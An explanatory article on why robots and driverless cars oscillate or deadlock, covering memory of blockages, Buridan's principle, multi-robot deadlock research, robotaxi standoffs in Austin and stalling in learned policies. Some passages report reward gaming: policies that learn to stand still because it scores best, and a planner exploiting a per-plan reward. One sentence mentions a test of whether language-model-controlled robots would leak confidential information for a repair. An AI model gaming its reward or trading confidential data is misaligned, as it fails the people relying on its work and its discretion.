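*Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (2023) therefore calls the half-share rule unsuitable for obstacles that don't react. In one simulation, van den Berg and colleagues treated a car as an obstacle that would not make way, and left the whole correction to the pedestrians. A robot could likewise assume that no person will make way, and make the whole correction itself. But if an attentive person also makes the whole correction, both move too far, both return, and the original oscillation resumes. People often get into the same back-and-forth with each other and resolve it, but Snape and colleagues say robots can't.

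### A blockage that disappears from the map

A robot can also go back and forth because its map loses information the robot gathered earlier. Suppose the robot reaches the near door, 20 seconds from its goal, and finds the door locked. The route through the far door takes 80 seconds from there. The software records the blockage but deletes old obstacles after 20 seconds. If the robot has set off for the far door, it then has 60 seconds left to travel, but the map shows a 40-second route back through the near door, so it turns around.

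- 0 seconds: the near door is locked, so the robot heads for the far one.
- 20 seconds: the software deletes the blockage. Continuing would take 60 seconds, and going back through the near door appears to take 40, so the robot turns round.
- 40 seconds: the robot finds the near door locked again and heads for the far one.

Keeping the record for more than 30 seconds helps, because by then both routes appear to take another 50 seconds and the robot continues to the far door. A margin meant for sensor noise doesn't help, because the robot expects to save 20 seconds by switching routes.

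Designers have good reason to delete old obstacles, since people and trolleys move away and would otherwise clutter the map. The same loop can follow if a recovery routine mistakes a real obstacle for a false one and clears it. Howard recalls a drive in the Czech Republic on which a satnav kept routing the driver onto a closed motorway, which the driver then had to leave again. The Waymo that circled a parking lot may have been caught in a similar loop.

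Remembering for too long also wastes time. If someone unlocks the near door after five minutes but the robot keeps its record that the door was locked, every later trip takes a minute longer than it needs to. Howard found in simulation that learned avoidance can persist even when the robot can fully see a safe, shorter route. One compromise is to keep the record until the current trip ends and try the door again on the next.

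### Can a robot always decide in time?

Better margins and memory make these loops rare, but Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no device can be guaranteed to make a discrete choice within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuous input. The principle is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher associated with the story of an ass that starves midway between two bales of hay.

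The proof needs only continuity, meaning that neighbouring starting points lead to neighbouring paths, as in the earlier case of a robot passing a round obstacle. An ass that starts at either bale stays there, so between the bales there must be some starting points from which the ass has reached neither bale after an hour or any other fixed time.

These starting points can be extremely rare. Suppose the bales are 2 metres apart and the ass doubles its distance from the midpoint every second. It needs about 10 seconds to reach a bale if it starts a millimetre off centre, and about 20 seconds if it starts a thousandth of a millimetre off. So only about one starting point in a thousand leaves it undecided after 10 seconds, and about one in a million after 20.

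Lamport answers two common objections. A driver at a railway crossing who follows the rule "if unsure, stop" must still decide whether they are unsure, which is another choice of the same kind. Random vibration might shake the ass off the midpoint, but it could just as easily push the ass back after it had started to move away.

For a vehicle, it matters whether stopping is safe. In another of Lamport's examples, a driver approaches a tree in the middle of the road and has to go left or right. From some starting positions, a driver who keeps up speed will hit the tree. One who slows down as the choice gets closer can always stop before the tree, and then has unlimited time to choose. The designer of a driverless car can therefore guarantee that it won't hit the tree, but not that it will get past the tree by a deadline.

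Software that compares two stored numbers finishes on time even if they are equal, so the principle doesn't mean that a vehicle's computer will hang whenever two routes score nearly the same. The difficulty arises earlier, when circuits turn a continuous signal into digital values, and engineers make the chance of failure there negligible by allowing a little extra time. A well-designed mechanism would almost never take a full minute to decide, so the principle doesn't explain a robot that dithers for that long either. Lamport left open whether the problem it describes has ever caused a real road accident.

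The principle also applies to hysteresis. With a margin of 0.5, there is still a borderline case where route B scores almost exactly 0.5 better than route A. But once the robot has switched to B, it won't return until A scores 0.5 better than B. The difference between the scores has to change by 1.0 for that to happen, so a small fluctuation in the measurements can make the robot switch once but not switch back.

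## How do several robots lock one another in place?

Suppose three delivery robots enter a small junction from different corridors and start to drive round it. Robot A needs the patch of floor under B, B needs the patch under C, and C needs the patch under A. Each robot waits for the one ahead to leave, so none moves. If all three drove forward together they would get through, but each robot's software requires the patch ahead to be empty before the robot sets off.

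Early operating systems had the same problem when programs shared tape drives and memory. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, named four conditions that a deadlock requires. Each has a counterpart on a road or in an aisle:

- Mutual exclusion: only one program can use a resource at a time. Two robots can't occupy the same floor.
- Waiting while holding: a program keeps what it has while it waits for more. A robot still takes up floor while it waits for the next patch.
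- No preemption: nothing can take a resource away from a program. A robot stays where it is until it drives off.
- Circular waiting: each program in a chain waits for something that the next one holds, and the last waits for the first.

Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock. A program can request everything it needs at once, and a robot can likewise reserve the whole junction before it enters. A program that doesn't get what it needs can also release everything it holds and start again, but a robot always takes up some floor, so it can only give up its current spot by backing into free space behind it.

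### Two robots face to face

The smallest circle has two robots, each waiting for the other. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems*, worked out what this looks like when each robot runs its own safety filter. The filters keep the robots' centres at least a set distance apart. In a deadlock the nominal controllers still pull the robots toward their goals, and the filters cancel the pull. For each robot, the filter's equations then give

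k × (goal − robot) = ½μ × (other robot − robot),

where the words in brackets stand for positions, k is the strength of the pull, and μ is a positive number that measures how hard the filter pushes back. Unlike the push in a potential field, μ takes whatever value cancels the pull.

The equation means that each robot's goal lies directly behind the other robot, so both robots and both goals are on one line. The robots are also exactly the safety distance apart, since the filters would let them move closer if they were any farther apart. If the goals are 10 metres apart and the safety distance is 1 metre, one robot might stop 6 metres short of its goal and the other 5.

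Grover, Liu and Sycara proved in *Why Does Symmetry Cause Deadlocks?* that a difference between two robots doesn't prevent deadlock if they start on the line between their goals. With a safety distance of 1 metre and a filter constant of 1 per second, for example, a robot whose controller commands 1 metre per second starts to brake when the other is 4.2 metres away, and one at half that speed starts at 2.4 metres. They still come to rest face to face.

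On open floor, though, this standstill is an unstable saddle point, like the one in front of a round obstacle. Suppose two velocity-controlled robots with equal k are slightly out of line with their goals. The filters stop them from approaching each other but not from sliding sideways, so the misalignment grows at a rate of k times the distance between the goals, divided by the safety distance. With k = 0.2 per second and the distances above, it doubles about every third of a second.

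Grover and colleagues found that their small wheeled robots locked only if they started in perfect alignment. This was hard to arrange, so the team began its tests from a staged deadlock. The tests therefore show that the robots can leave a deadlock, but not how often robots get into one. In a narrow aisle, the walls keep robots from sliding sideways, so two robots can stay face to face even if they are badly aligned.

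### Turning around each other

Three robots can lock in a triangle, with every pair at the safety distance, or in a chain, where only the middle robot is at the safety distance from both of the others. Any of the three can be in the middle of the chain, so there are four arrangements, counting the triangle. For four robots, Grover and colleagues counted 18 by computer. Ten robots have almost two million arrangements in rings and open chains alone, so solving each one separately is not feasible.

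For two or three robots, they designed a procedure with three phases:

1. The robots drive normally with their safety filters on. The software checks whether the speed and the filtered command are both close to zero while the robot is still far from its goal.
2. If so, the robots turn around their common centre, keeping the safety distance, until they have swapped places.
3. The robots switch to their nominal controllers and drive to their goals.

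After two robots circle each other by half a turn, each has its goal in front of it and the other robot behind it. Grover and colleagues proved that the distance between them never shrinks after that if the goals are farther apart than the safety distance and the controllers don't overshoot. A random nudge is simpler and often works, but it comes with no such proof, and the robots may fall back into the same deadlock.

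Two round robots 60 centimetres wide, with their centres 1 metre apart, sweep out a circle 1.6 metres across as they turn, so they couldn't do this in a doorway or in most single-lane aisles. The safety filter is off in the third phase, and the proof covers only the robots in the group, so something else has to stop a robot if a person walks in front of it.

### Doorways and crossings

In *Deadlock-free, safe, and decentralized multi-robot navigation in social mini-games*, Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2025) present a controller that copies how one person slows down for another at a doorway. They call a conflict at a doorway or crossing a "social mini-game".

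Suppose that two robots of length l are both a distance d from the doorway. The first has to travel d + l to clear it, while the second has to travel only d to reach it. To avoid a collision, the first must be faster by a factor of at least

(d + l) / d = 1 + l/d.

For robots half a metre long, the factor is 1.28 when they are 1.8 metres away and 2 when they are half a metre away. A small change of speed is therefore enough if the robots make it early, but Chandra and colleagues always use a factor of 2 so that the change is also large enough when the robots make it late.

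The software looks for the smallest combined change that achieves this. If the robots are driving at 1.01 and 0.99 metres per second, the faster one speeds up to about 1.2 and the slower one slows to 0.6, while both stay on their paths. The software detects an approaching deadlock by measuring the angle between the robots' relative position and relative velocity vectors, adjusted for the angle of approach. If the result is below about 18 degrees, the robots are too evenly matched.

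If the speeds are exactly equal, the software runs an auction. Each robot bids according to how urgent its trip is, and the highest bidder goes first. The auction needs a central program that all the robots can reach, but Chandra and colleagues say that exact ties are rare. Near-ties may be a bigger problem, because if both robots measure speed with a 3 percent error, each may calculate that it is faster and speed up. Chandra and colleagues leave the effect of such errors to future work.

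When the robot meets a person, it makes the whole speed change itself, either slowing to half the person's speed or speeding up to twice that speed, as far as its motors allow. One of the test robots has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, so it can't go twice as fast as someone walking at 1 metre per second. It could still go first, but only if it sped up at least a metre before the doorway. The method fails if the person stands still in the doorway, because no change of speed gets the robot past.

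In simulation, Chandra and colleagues compared their controller with several others at a doorway, an intersection and a hallway. Three controllers with no way to break ties deadlocked in every run, while theirs and the others with an explicit way to break ties never did. The results therefore support tie-breaking in general more than this particular rule. Their controller did produce smoother motion. At the doorway, its robots strayed 9 centimetres from their preferred paths on average, compared with 15 centimetres when an auction broke ties and 1.87 metres when random nudges did.

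There were few physical trials. Two small cars were tested at a half-metre gap with five combinations of speeds, and they succeeded only in the three where one car was at least twice as fast as the other. In demonstrations with a person, a robot slowed down and followed the person through the doorway, and at an intersection it sped up when the person hesitated. A robot using a standard planner touched the person at the doorway and stopped abruptly at the intersection. The paper gives no success rates for these encounters.

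### When should a robot start to avoid a deadlock?

A robot that reacts too early takes detours to avoid deadlocks that would never have happened. The rotating Lyapunov function that Reis and colleagues proposed in 2020 had this weakness. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rotation but switches it on gradually.

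Their robots already calculate a barrier function h for every other robot, and the software uses it to compute a risk R:

R = average over the other robots of (−rate of change of h − α(h)) + a constant.

R rises when the gaps are small or closing quickly. An S-shaped function turns R into an indicator between 0 and 1. The robot drives straight for its goal when the indicator is near 0, uses the full rotation when it is near 1, and blends the two in between.

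Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulation with four robots that started on the sides of a square and each swapped places with the one opposite. The robots stalled in the middle with an ordinary filter. They arrived with the 2020 method but swerved early. With the indicator, they drove straight until they were close to one another and arrived sooner. The advantage held in simulations with up to 12 robots. Four real robots also swapped places around a fifth that stood still, while a motion-capture system supplied their positions.

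The average in the formula could make the indicator miss deadlocks outside such symmetrical tests. Suppose that α(h) = h and h is the squared distance minus 1. Two robots locked 1 metre apart contribute 0 to each other's average, but a third robot 10 metres away contributes −99 and pulls the average down to about −50. An indicator tuned for four robots meeting in the middle may then stay near 0 while two robots are stuck. A natural fix would be to count only nearby robots.

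This method handles more robots at once than the speed rule and doesn't depend on one being faster. But it needs more information, because each robot has to know the position and velocity of all the others. The robots also need room to swerve, which they don't have in a doorway.

### Central traffic control

A warehouse operator owns all the robots and can direct them from one computer. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* gives an idea of how much this central control helps. It compares controllers in 100 simulated runs, each with five robots crossing an enclosed area between random points. The last column shows the results after the researchers widened the safety margins to make up for small violations.

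| Controller | Mean time | Gridlocked runs | Gridlocked runs with wider margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central computer commands every robot | 13.0 s | 0 | 0 |
| Each robot does all the avoiding | 17.4 s | 3 | 11 |
| Each robot does half the avoiding | 17.3 s | 4 | 5 |
| Each robot predicts the others and corrects its errors | 12.8 s | 0 | 0 |

The central computer and the controller in the last row both prevented gridlock, although the last-row controller sends no messages. Under that controller, each robot calculates the best action for every robot, carries out its own part, and compares the others' actual accelerations with its calculation. In this small test, accurately estimating what the others would do worked as well as a radio link. The times exclude gridlocked runs, which makes the two controllers in the middle rows look better than they are.

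Warehouses can also prevent deadlock with traffic rules, such as requiring robots to reserve an aisle before entering. Suppose an aisle is 20 metres long and one robot wide, and robots drive at 1 metre per second. A scheduler gives robot A the aisle for the first 20 seconds and robot B, coming the other way, the next 20. Neither robot enters until it has the whole aisle, so neither can hold part of it while waiting for the rest, which is one of the conditions for deadlock. If a person delays A for 30 seconds, B's slot begins while A is still inside. The scheduler can keep B out until A reports that it has left, but then B and everything behind it must wait.

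One-way aisles prevent head-on meetings without a scheduler, but they make trips longer. If the aisles are 3 metres apart, a robot that has passed its shelf by a metre has to drive 45 metres around the block to return. One-way traffic can still deadlock if robots fill every space in a loop and each waits for the one ahead, so the operator has to keep at least one space empty.

With fixed priorities, every robot has a rank, and when two meet, the lower-ranked one gives way. But it can't back up if another robot has followed it into the aisle. The robot behind must then back up first, whatever its rank. At a busy crossing, a low-ranked robot may also wait indefinitely while higher-ranked robots keep passing. Letting robots go in order of arrival is fairer, but Chandra and colleagues note that it causes long waits when many arrive together.

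All of these methods depend on assumptions that a visitor can break.

| Method | What the robots must share | Effect of a person or vehicle outside the system |
|---|---|---|
| Turning around each other, Grover and colleagues | The same procedure, started at the same time | The proof no longer applies, and the filter is off at the end |
| Changing speed, Chandra and colleagues | Nothing, except in an exact tie | The robot must make the whole change, and can't pass someone standing still |
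| Deadlock indicator, Zhang and colleagues | Everyone's position and velocity | The indicator omits anyone the system doesn't track |
| Reservations | Regular contact with a scheduler | The visitor has no reservation, so the schedule is wrong |
| One-way aisles | A map | Someone coming the wrong way meets a robot that may not reverse |
| Fixed priorities | Each robot's rank | The visitor has no rank |

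Warehouse operators can keep visitors out or stop the robots when someone enters, but cities can't do either on their streets, where a robot may also meet robots from other companies.

### Standoffs in Austin

On 3 November 2026, a Waymo stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi, in Austin, Texas. Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab, wrote that the Waymo had turned right at a traffic light "directly into the wrong lane" while a second Waymo came up behind the Cybercab. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reported the case from Dowling's posts and photos.

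The Cybercab and the Waymo in front blocked each other's way, and the second Waymo blocked the Cybercab from behind. The Cybercab may have had no safe way to move, so its wait looks justified. It could have left if either Waymo had reversed.

It is unclear why the first Waymo was in that lane or why it didn't back out. Its software may have misinterpreted the road, or something may have blocked the correct lane. Its planner may then have rejected reversing because backing toward a junction can be dangerous. If so, a fault or a detour led to a conflict of objectives. Alvarez doesn't report an explanation from either company, how long the standoff lasted or how it ended.

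A similar standoff had drawn attention a week earlier. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, describes a video of a Cybercab, a Waymo and a Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi, blocking one another as pedestrians watched. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) places the scene on a narrow Austin street with cars parked on both sides. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab reversed to make room, and that repeated movements back and forth didn't free them. If so, the cars were also oscillating. Herger mentions earlier "duels" between two robotaxis, so these meetings may be getting more common as the fleets grow.

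### Who backs up?

凤凰网 reported that the three fleets cannot communicate or negotiate who goes first, but cited no company or official. The videos are consistent with that claim, though they would look much the same if the cars could exchange messages but had no rule for this situation. Human drivers settle who goes first with a glance or a wave.

Rival fleets could manage without a radio link if they all followed one rule based on what every car can detect, such as requiring the car with clear road behind it to back up. In Dowling's case, that rule would have required the first Waymo to reverse, provided that nothing was behind it. But the Cybercab may have hidden the second Waymo from the first one's sensors. The first Waymo could then have classified the Cybercab as free to reverse, and both cars would have kept waiting.

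A message such as "I am boxed in" would solve that, but it requires a common format and some assurance that the message is true. Without that assurance, a company might program its cars to send the message whenever doing so saves time. Auctions can discourage such false reports. In the auction Chandra and colleagues use, a robot pays for the delay it causes to those behind it, which makes an honest bid its best choice. Rival companies would still have to agree on who runs the auction and what the payments are worth.

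Waymo could have resolved the November standoff more simply, without Tesla's agreement, by moving either of its two cars. That would have freed the third car, the Cybercab. Waymo's system would have had to detect that two of its cars were blocking the same vehicle, and it is unclear whether it can.

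## Do robots that learn from data get stuck too?

In most of the cases so far, an engineer could point to the rule, score or equation that stopped the robot. Many newer robots run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings directly into commands. Engineers don't write rules such as "keep a metre away" into the network, but it can still stall if its training examples or rewards favour standing still.

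### A stopped car that stays stopped

In imitation learning, a network learns from recordings of an expert driver to match the expert's commands as closely as possible. Suppose a car records ten frames a second while it waits 30 seconds at a red light. That gives 300 frames at zero speed, and the driver presses the accelerator in only the last three. The rule "at zero speed, don't accelerate" matches the driver in 99 percent of the frames and doesn't depend on the traffic light.

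A car that follows this rule deadlocks after its first stop. Because its speed is zero, the network commands no acceleration, and the car stays still even when the light turns green. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*.

Researchers studied inertia in a driving simulator, using a network that received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. The network needed the speed because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. They attributed a failed trip to inertia if the car had stood still, without using the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before the time limit. A car waiting for a good reason, such as a traffic jam, could also meet this test.

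The share of trips that failed this way rose as the training data increased from 2 hours to 100, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. Extra hours of ordinary driving mostly repeat situations already in the training data, so they strengthen the shortcut more than they correct it.

Codevilla and colleagues then trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well, so that it would rely more on visual cues such as free road and traffic lights. This raised the success rate in an unfamiliar town and weather from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets, but only from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, and some cars still stalled.

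Two of their networks had the same design and training data but behaved differently because of the random numbers used during training. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other timed out more often and tended to stop where there was no danger.

### Can engineers just remove the speed reading?

Cars driven by the *TransFuser* system stopped too much, even though it had no speed input. *TransFuser* (2022) reports that a rule making the car creep forward greatly increased the distance completed, with a similar infraction score. The paper suggests that unbalanced training data also contributes to the problem.

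A network can also switch to a different shortcut. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a simulated drone on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through forests. On recorded flights, its commands were typically within 0.02 metres per second of the expert's. When it flew by itself, it failed all 60 missions, either crashing or running out of time.

To find the cause, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another moment. A different camera image typically changed the command by 0.01 metres per second, but a different previous command changed it by 0.85. The network was mostly repeating its last command. When Lee withheld that input, the network copied the drone's measured velocity instead.

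The same kind of test can help explain why a car won't move. A learned policy has no written objective that an engineer can relax, but the engineer can change one reading and keep the rest. For example, the engineer can change the speed reading from zero to 5 metres per second and keep the same camera image. If the network then presses the accelerator, the zero speed reading was keeping the car stopped.

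Researchers call this tendency to repeat the last action the copycat problem, and it can cause crashes as well as stalls. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes a car that meets a pedestrian. The expert brakes immediately, but a copycat network keeps driving because it was driving a moment ago.

One remedy is to let the network control the machine and record what an expert would have done in the situations it gets into. This gave Lee's drone its first successes, in 21 percent of 180 missions, but more rounds of the same training didn't help. Adding a safety layer raised successes to 52 percent and cut crashes from 72 to 22 percent, but timeouts rose from 3 to 23 percent because some missions that would have crashed ran out of time instead.

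The expert can also teach the learner to stall. In a simulator, the expert is usually a program that has the exact position of every car and pedestrian, including those hidden from the learner's cameras. If it brakes for a hidden pedestrian, the learner receives an example of stopping for no visible reason. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) limited the expert to hazards the learner could also see and made it drive more cautiously when visibility was poor. With the same network, the driving score on a set of long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1. The score combines distance completed with infractions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer stalls.

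*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) measured how long eight driving systems stood still on 220 simulated routes. Two early learned systems, UniAD and VAD, stood still for 46 and 48 percent of the time and succeeded on 11 and 18 percent of routes. TransFuser v6, built by Nguyen and colleagues, stood still for 20 percent of the time and succeeded on 86 percent of routes. A rule-based expert with exact information about its surroundings also stood still for 20 percent of the time, so many of TransFuser v6's stops were probably justified waits. Imitation therefore does not inevitably cause the inertia problem, at least in simulation.

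### Averaging left and right

Imitation can also fail when the experts disagree. Suppose a pillar stands in a robot's path. Half the demonstrators pass 1 metre to the left of its centre and half pass 1 metre to the right. The network has to predict a single sideways position y, with right as positive, and training penalises the square of its error. Its average penalty is

½(y + 1)² + ½(y − 1)² = y² + 1,

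which is smallest at y = 0. The network steers straight at the pillar, which no demonstrator did. If a separate collision check stops the robot in time, it ends up stationary with open floor on both sides.

An uneven split doesn't necessarily help. If 70 percent of the demonstrators pass on the right, the best prediction is 0.4 metres to the right, and a robot that needs 0.8 metres to clear the pillar would still hit it. Averaging also affects speed. If half the drivers wait at a junction and half cross it at 2 metres per second, the network makes the vehicle creep forward at 1 metre per second.

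Penalising the absolute error instead of its square makes the network follow the majority's path when the split is 70 to 30. But with an even split, every position between the two paths has the same average penalty, so the network may still aim for the pillar.

Many newer policies sample instead of averaging. They start with random numbers and transform them into one complete sequence of movements that resembles a demonstration. Some random numbers produce a sequence that passes on the left and others one that passes on the right, but few produce one that goes through the middle.

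Indecision can return if the robot draws a new sequence too often. Suppose it moves 20 centimetres sideways with each decision, and four moves in the same direction would clear the pillar. If it draws a new sequence at every decision, with left and right always equally likely, it needs 16 decisions on average (the square of four) and may reach the pillar first. In practice, the odds usually shift once the robot is on one side, because most demonstrations from there continue the same way, so the risk is greatest near the middle.

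Following each sequence for longer reduces the dithering, but like any commitment period, it delays the response to a person who steps out. Lee's drone can instead reuse the same random numbers from one decision to the next. Lee proved that this limits how much consecutive sequences differ. That makes the motion smoother but doesn't guarantee that the drone gets past the obstacle. Another method, real-time chunking, keeps the part of the old sequence that overlaps the new one and fills in the rest.

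*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), by the winners of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated household tasks, reports that randomness worked surprisingly well when the robot had to keep searching for something. It could also send the robot over the same area repeatedly.

### When standing still earns the most reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy practises, usually in simulation, and training favours the behaviour that earns the most reward. Suppose arrival pays 10 points, a collision costs 100, and the robot has a 12 percent chance of a collision on the way. The expected reward for setting off is

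0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100 = −3.2.

Standing still brings no reward or penalty, so the robot's best policy is to stay still unless the chance of a collision falls below about 9.1 percent. If the crowd thins and the chance drops to 5 percent, moving has an expected reward of 4.5, so the robot should go.

A robot may never learn to recognise that moment. Early in training, a robot that collides in half its attempts has an expected reward of −45 per attempt. Standing still scores much better, but a robot that stands still gets no practice at steering.

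Designers can add a penalty for each second that passes. At 0.1 points a second, a robot that stands still until a 60-second limit loses 6 points. A 20-second trip with the original collision risk has an expected reward of −5.2, so the robot sets off. The trip is as likely to end in a collision as before, because the penalty changes only the rewards.

The scores researchers use to compare driving systems can contain the same mistake. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a widely used simulated test. The score divided each trip into one-second segments and counted those without harsh acceleration or turning. Segments in which the car stood still always passed, while errors in the code made most moving segments fail. Across eight driving systems, the correlation between the comfort score and time spent standing still was 0.97. Fixing the code reduced it to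 0.66, and scoring by distance instead of time reduced it to 0.06.

Other scores reward too little stopping. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes a test course with gaps too narrow to pass, where an agent that never stopped at them scored higher than the agents that always did. The paper also found that learned driving agents differed from the expert mostly in their decisions to stop.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error while adapting a publicly released driving planner to a new car and city. They tested it in 90 simulated events of four seconds each, half of which they chose because the original planner had failed there.

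| Training | Collisions | Stalls | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner as released | 4.4% | 10.0% | 82.2% |
| Imitation of human drivers in the new city | 7.8% | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.7% | 14.1% | 84.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 1.5% | 95.2% |

Imitation removed the stalls but nearly doubled the collisions, while reinforcement learning alone did the reverse. Combining them worked much better than using either alone. Reinforcement learning here compares several of the planner's plans and makes the better ones more likely. If the planner rarely proposes setting off, there is little good driving to reinforce, which may be why imitation had to come first.

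When Zhu and colleagues followed imitation with a reward that scored each whole plan, stalls stayed at zero but collisions rose to 12.2 percent. The car carries out only about the first half-second of a plan before making another. Driving slightly too fast in that part barely changed the score, so the car did it again with every new plan. A reward that scored what the car actually did over several plans worked better. These events were too short to reveal a deadlock, since a car that stalls for four seconds may start moving in the fifth.

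### Learning to move through a crowd

Reinforcement learning can also get a robot moving where a conventional planner freezes. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) compared three systems in a simulated corridor, supermarket and airport. The learned policy received a laser scan, the robot's velocity and the next point on its route, and was rewarded during training when the robot reached its goal.

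A robot counted as frozen if its forward speed stayed below 0.2 metres per second for 10 seconds. It counted as lost if its estimate of its own position was more than 3 metres off for 10 seconds. The table gives the range across the three scenes.

| System | Frozen | Lost | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 65–84% | 16–32% | 0–3% |
| Learned collision avoidance | 5–17% | 63–86% | 4–24% |
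| Learned avoidance with a way to recover its position | 3–28% | 10–36% | 61–68% |

Learned avoidance greatly reduced freezing, but most of the robots then got lost because pedestrians hid the walls and corners they used to locate themselves. In the full system, a robot that is unsure of its position heads for a place with distinctive corners. It chooses the place using the policy's learned estimate of how easily it can get there through the crowd.

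In every scene, the three rates add up to 100 percent, so there is no separate category for collisions. The robot may have kept moving partly by bumping into people more often. A robot that got lost early also had less chance to freeze. Fan and colleagues also drove a real robot through a busy canteen, but reported no success rate for it.

### Robots that run on language models

Some robots use a language model to choose actions such as "drive forward one metre" from camera images and a written instruction. Others use a vision-language-action model, which directly produces the movements of the arm or wheels. Both kinds can repeat an action that isn't working.

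*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test by the company Andon Labs, gave language models control of a small wheeled robot. Each model had five attempts at each of six tasks related to delivering butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a 40 percent completion rate, while people controlling the same robot remotely averaged 95 percent.

In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.1 tried to get a better view of a paper bag. It turned the robot 45 degrees right, decided it had overshot, turned 90 degrees left twice, and gave up with the words "I'm lost!" In another task, the robot could drive at most 4 metres at a time. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the goal, even when the line passed through a wall. Some got round a corner only because repeated failed attempts happened to move the robot there.

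The models could also act too soon. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing a delivery, without waiting for anyone to take the butter. In a separate test, Andon Labs ran the battery down and made it appear to models that the charger was broken, to see whether they would share confidential information in exchange for a repair. Because of that purpose, the test provides little evidence of how often such robots get stuck.

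Tests that count repetition directly give very different figures. *VisGym* (2026) used another AI model to label runs in test environments, not on physical robots, and found repeated actions in more than 60 percent of the runs it analysed. *SpaceAct* (2026) classified 227 unsolved attempts at spatial tasks. In nearly half, the agent was stuck in a loop, repeatedly hitting an obstacle or moving the camera. In most of the rest, it stalled without looping.

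By contrast, *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) reports that a group of errors including loops and dead ends accounted for only about 10 percent of a navigation system's failures across 1,800 trials. The system routinely uses an explicit backtracking command, which may explain part of the difference. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because *VisGym* counts runs that contain a loop at any point, while the other two classify only failures.

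Robot arms can loop too. *FailureSpot* (2026) lists repeated, ineffective grasps as a recurring failure of vision-language-action models, and the BEHAVIOR winners saw their robot keep trying to drive while something blocked its base. A model with no memory of its last attempt is especially prone to this, because if a failed grasp leaves the object where it was, the model sees almost the same image and gives almost the same command.

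Small changes in what the model observes may break the loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), there were fewer loops when the observations were moderately noisy, and conditions with fewer loops had higher success rates (a correlation of −0.69 between loops and success). This doesn't prove that loops caused the failures, since a model that is already failing may start to repeat itself.

Newer models can do much better on some tasks. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 99.6 percent success on selected simulated tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a robot manipulation test, with changes only to its instructions. At that success rate, loops can't have caused many failures on those tasks.

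Even a capable model may hesitate on a real road because it takes too long to answer. *DrivingBench* (2026) tested current models in a Toyota Corolla that kept moving only while a command was active. The median time before a new movement command was 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra and 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable, which drove in a stop-and-go pattern. Each stop also made the next turn harder, because the steering took 4.0 seconds to complete most of a change from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling.

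Stopping can also give a model time to correct a mistake. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving test in which another car blocked the way. GPT-6 Astra misjudged the car's motion but braked and waited, recognised that the blockage was persistent, and chose to go round on the right. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, misread the scene and kept changing its actions, and its run ended in a timeout with a collision. Waiting worked for Astra because it kept reassessing the scene, and a model that stops reassessing will stay behind the blockage until time runs out.

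## Which rule should give way when two conflict?

Engineers who write out a robot's objectives, instead of training a network on examples, must decide which one gives way when two conflict. They can assign every objective a weight, rank them all in a strict order, or rank only the pairs they are sure about. These methods can lead to different choices in the same situation.

Suppose a driverless car meets a school bus on a narrow street. The bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, a folding stop sign that tells other drivers to stay where they are. The stop will last another 20 seconds. The car also has an instruction not to block buses, and its software estimates the probability p that it is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out. With the arm out, p should be close to zero, because a driver who is letting children off isn't trying to leave.

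### A price for every objective

A planner that uses a weighted sum multiplies each objective's shortfall by a weight, adds the results, and picks the plan with the lowest total. Suppose the car's designers set a penalty of 40 points for driving past a stop arm and 5 points for each second the car holds up a bus. Staying then has an expected penalty of 5 × 20 × p, or 100p, while driving past always adds 40.

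| Estimated chance of blocking the bus | Cost of staying | Cost of driving past | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 40 | Stay |
| 35% | 35 | 40 | Stay |
| 45% | 45 | 40 | Drive past |

The street and the weights are the same in the last two rows, but a rise of ten percentage points in the estimate makes the car drive past children getting off a bus.

An unrelated change can have the same effect. If another engineer adds a penalty of half a point for each second that passengers wait, the total penalty for staying rises by 10 points. At an estimate of 35 percent, that total is now 45, and the car drives past.

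Raising the penalty for passing to 400 points prevents this in a 20-second stop, where the penalty for blocking the bus can't exceed 100. But the software may expect a three-minute stop, perhaps because the driver is helping a child in a wheelchair. At an estimate of 45 percent, the penalty for staying is then 5 × 180 × 0.45 = 405 points, and the car passes the bus.

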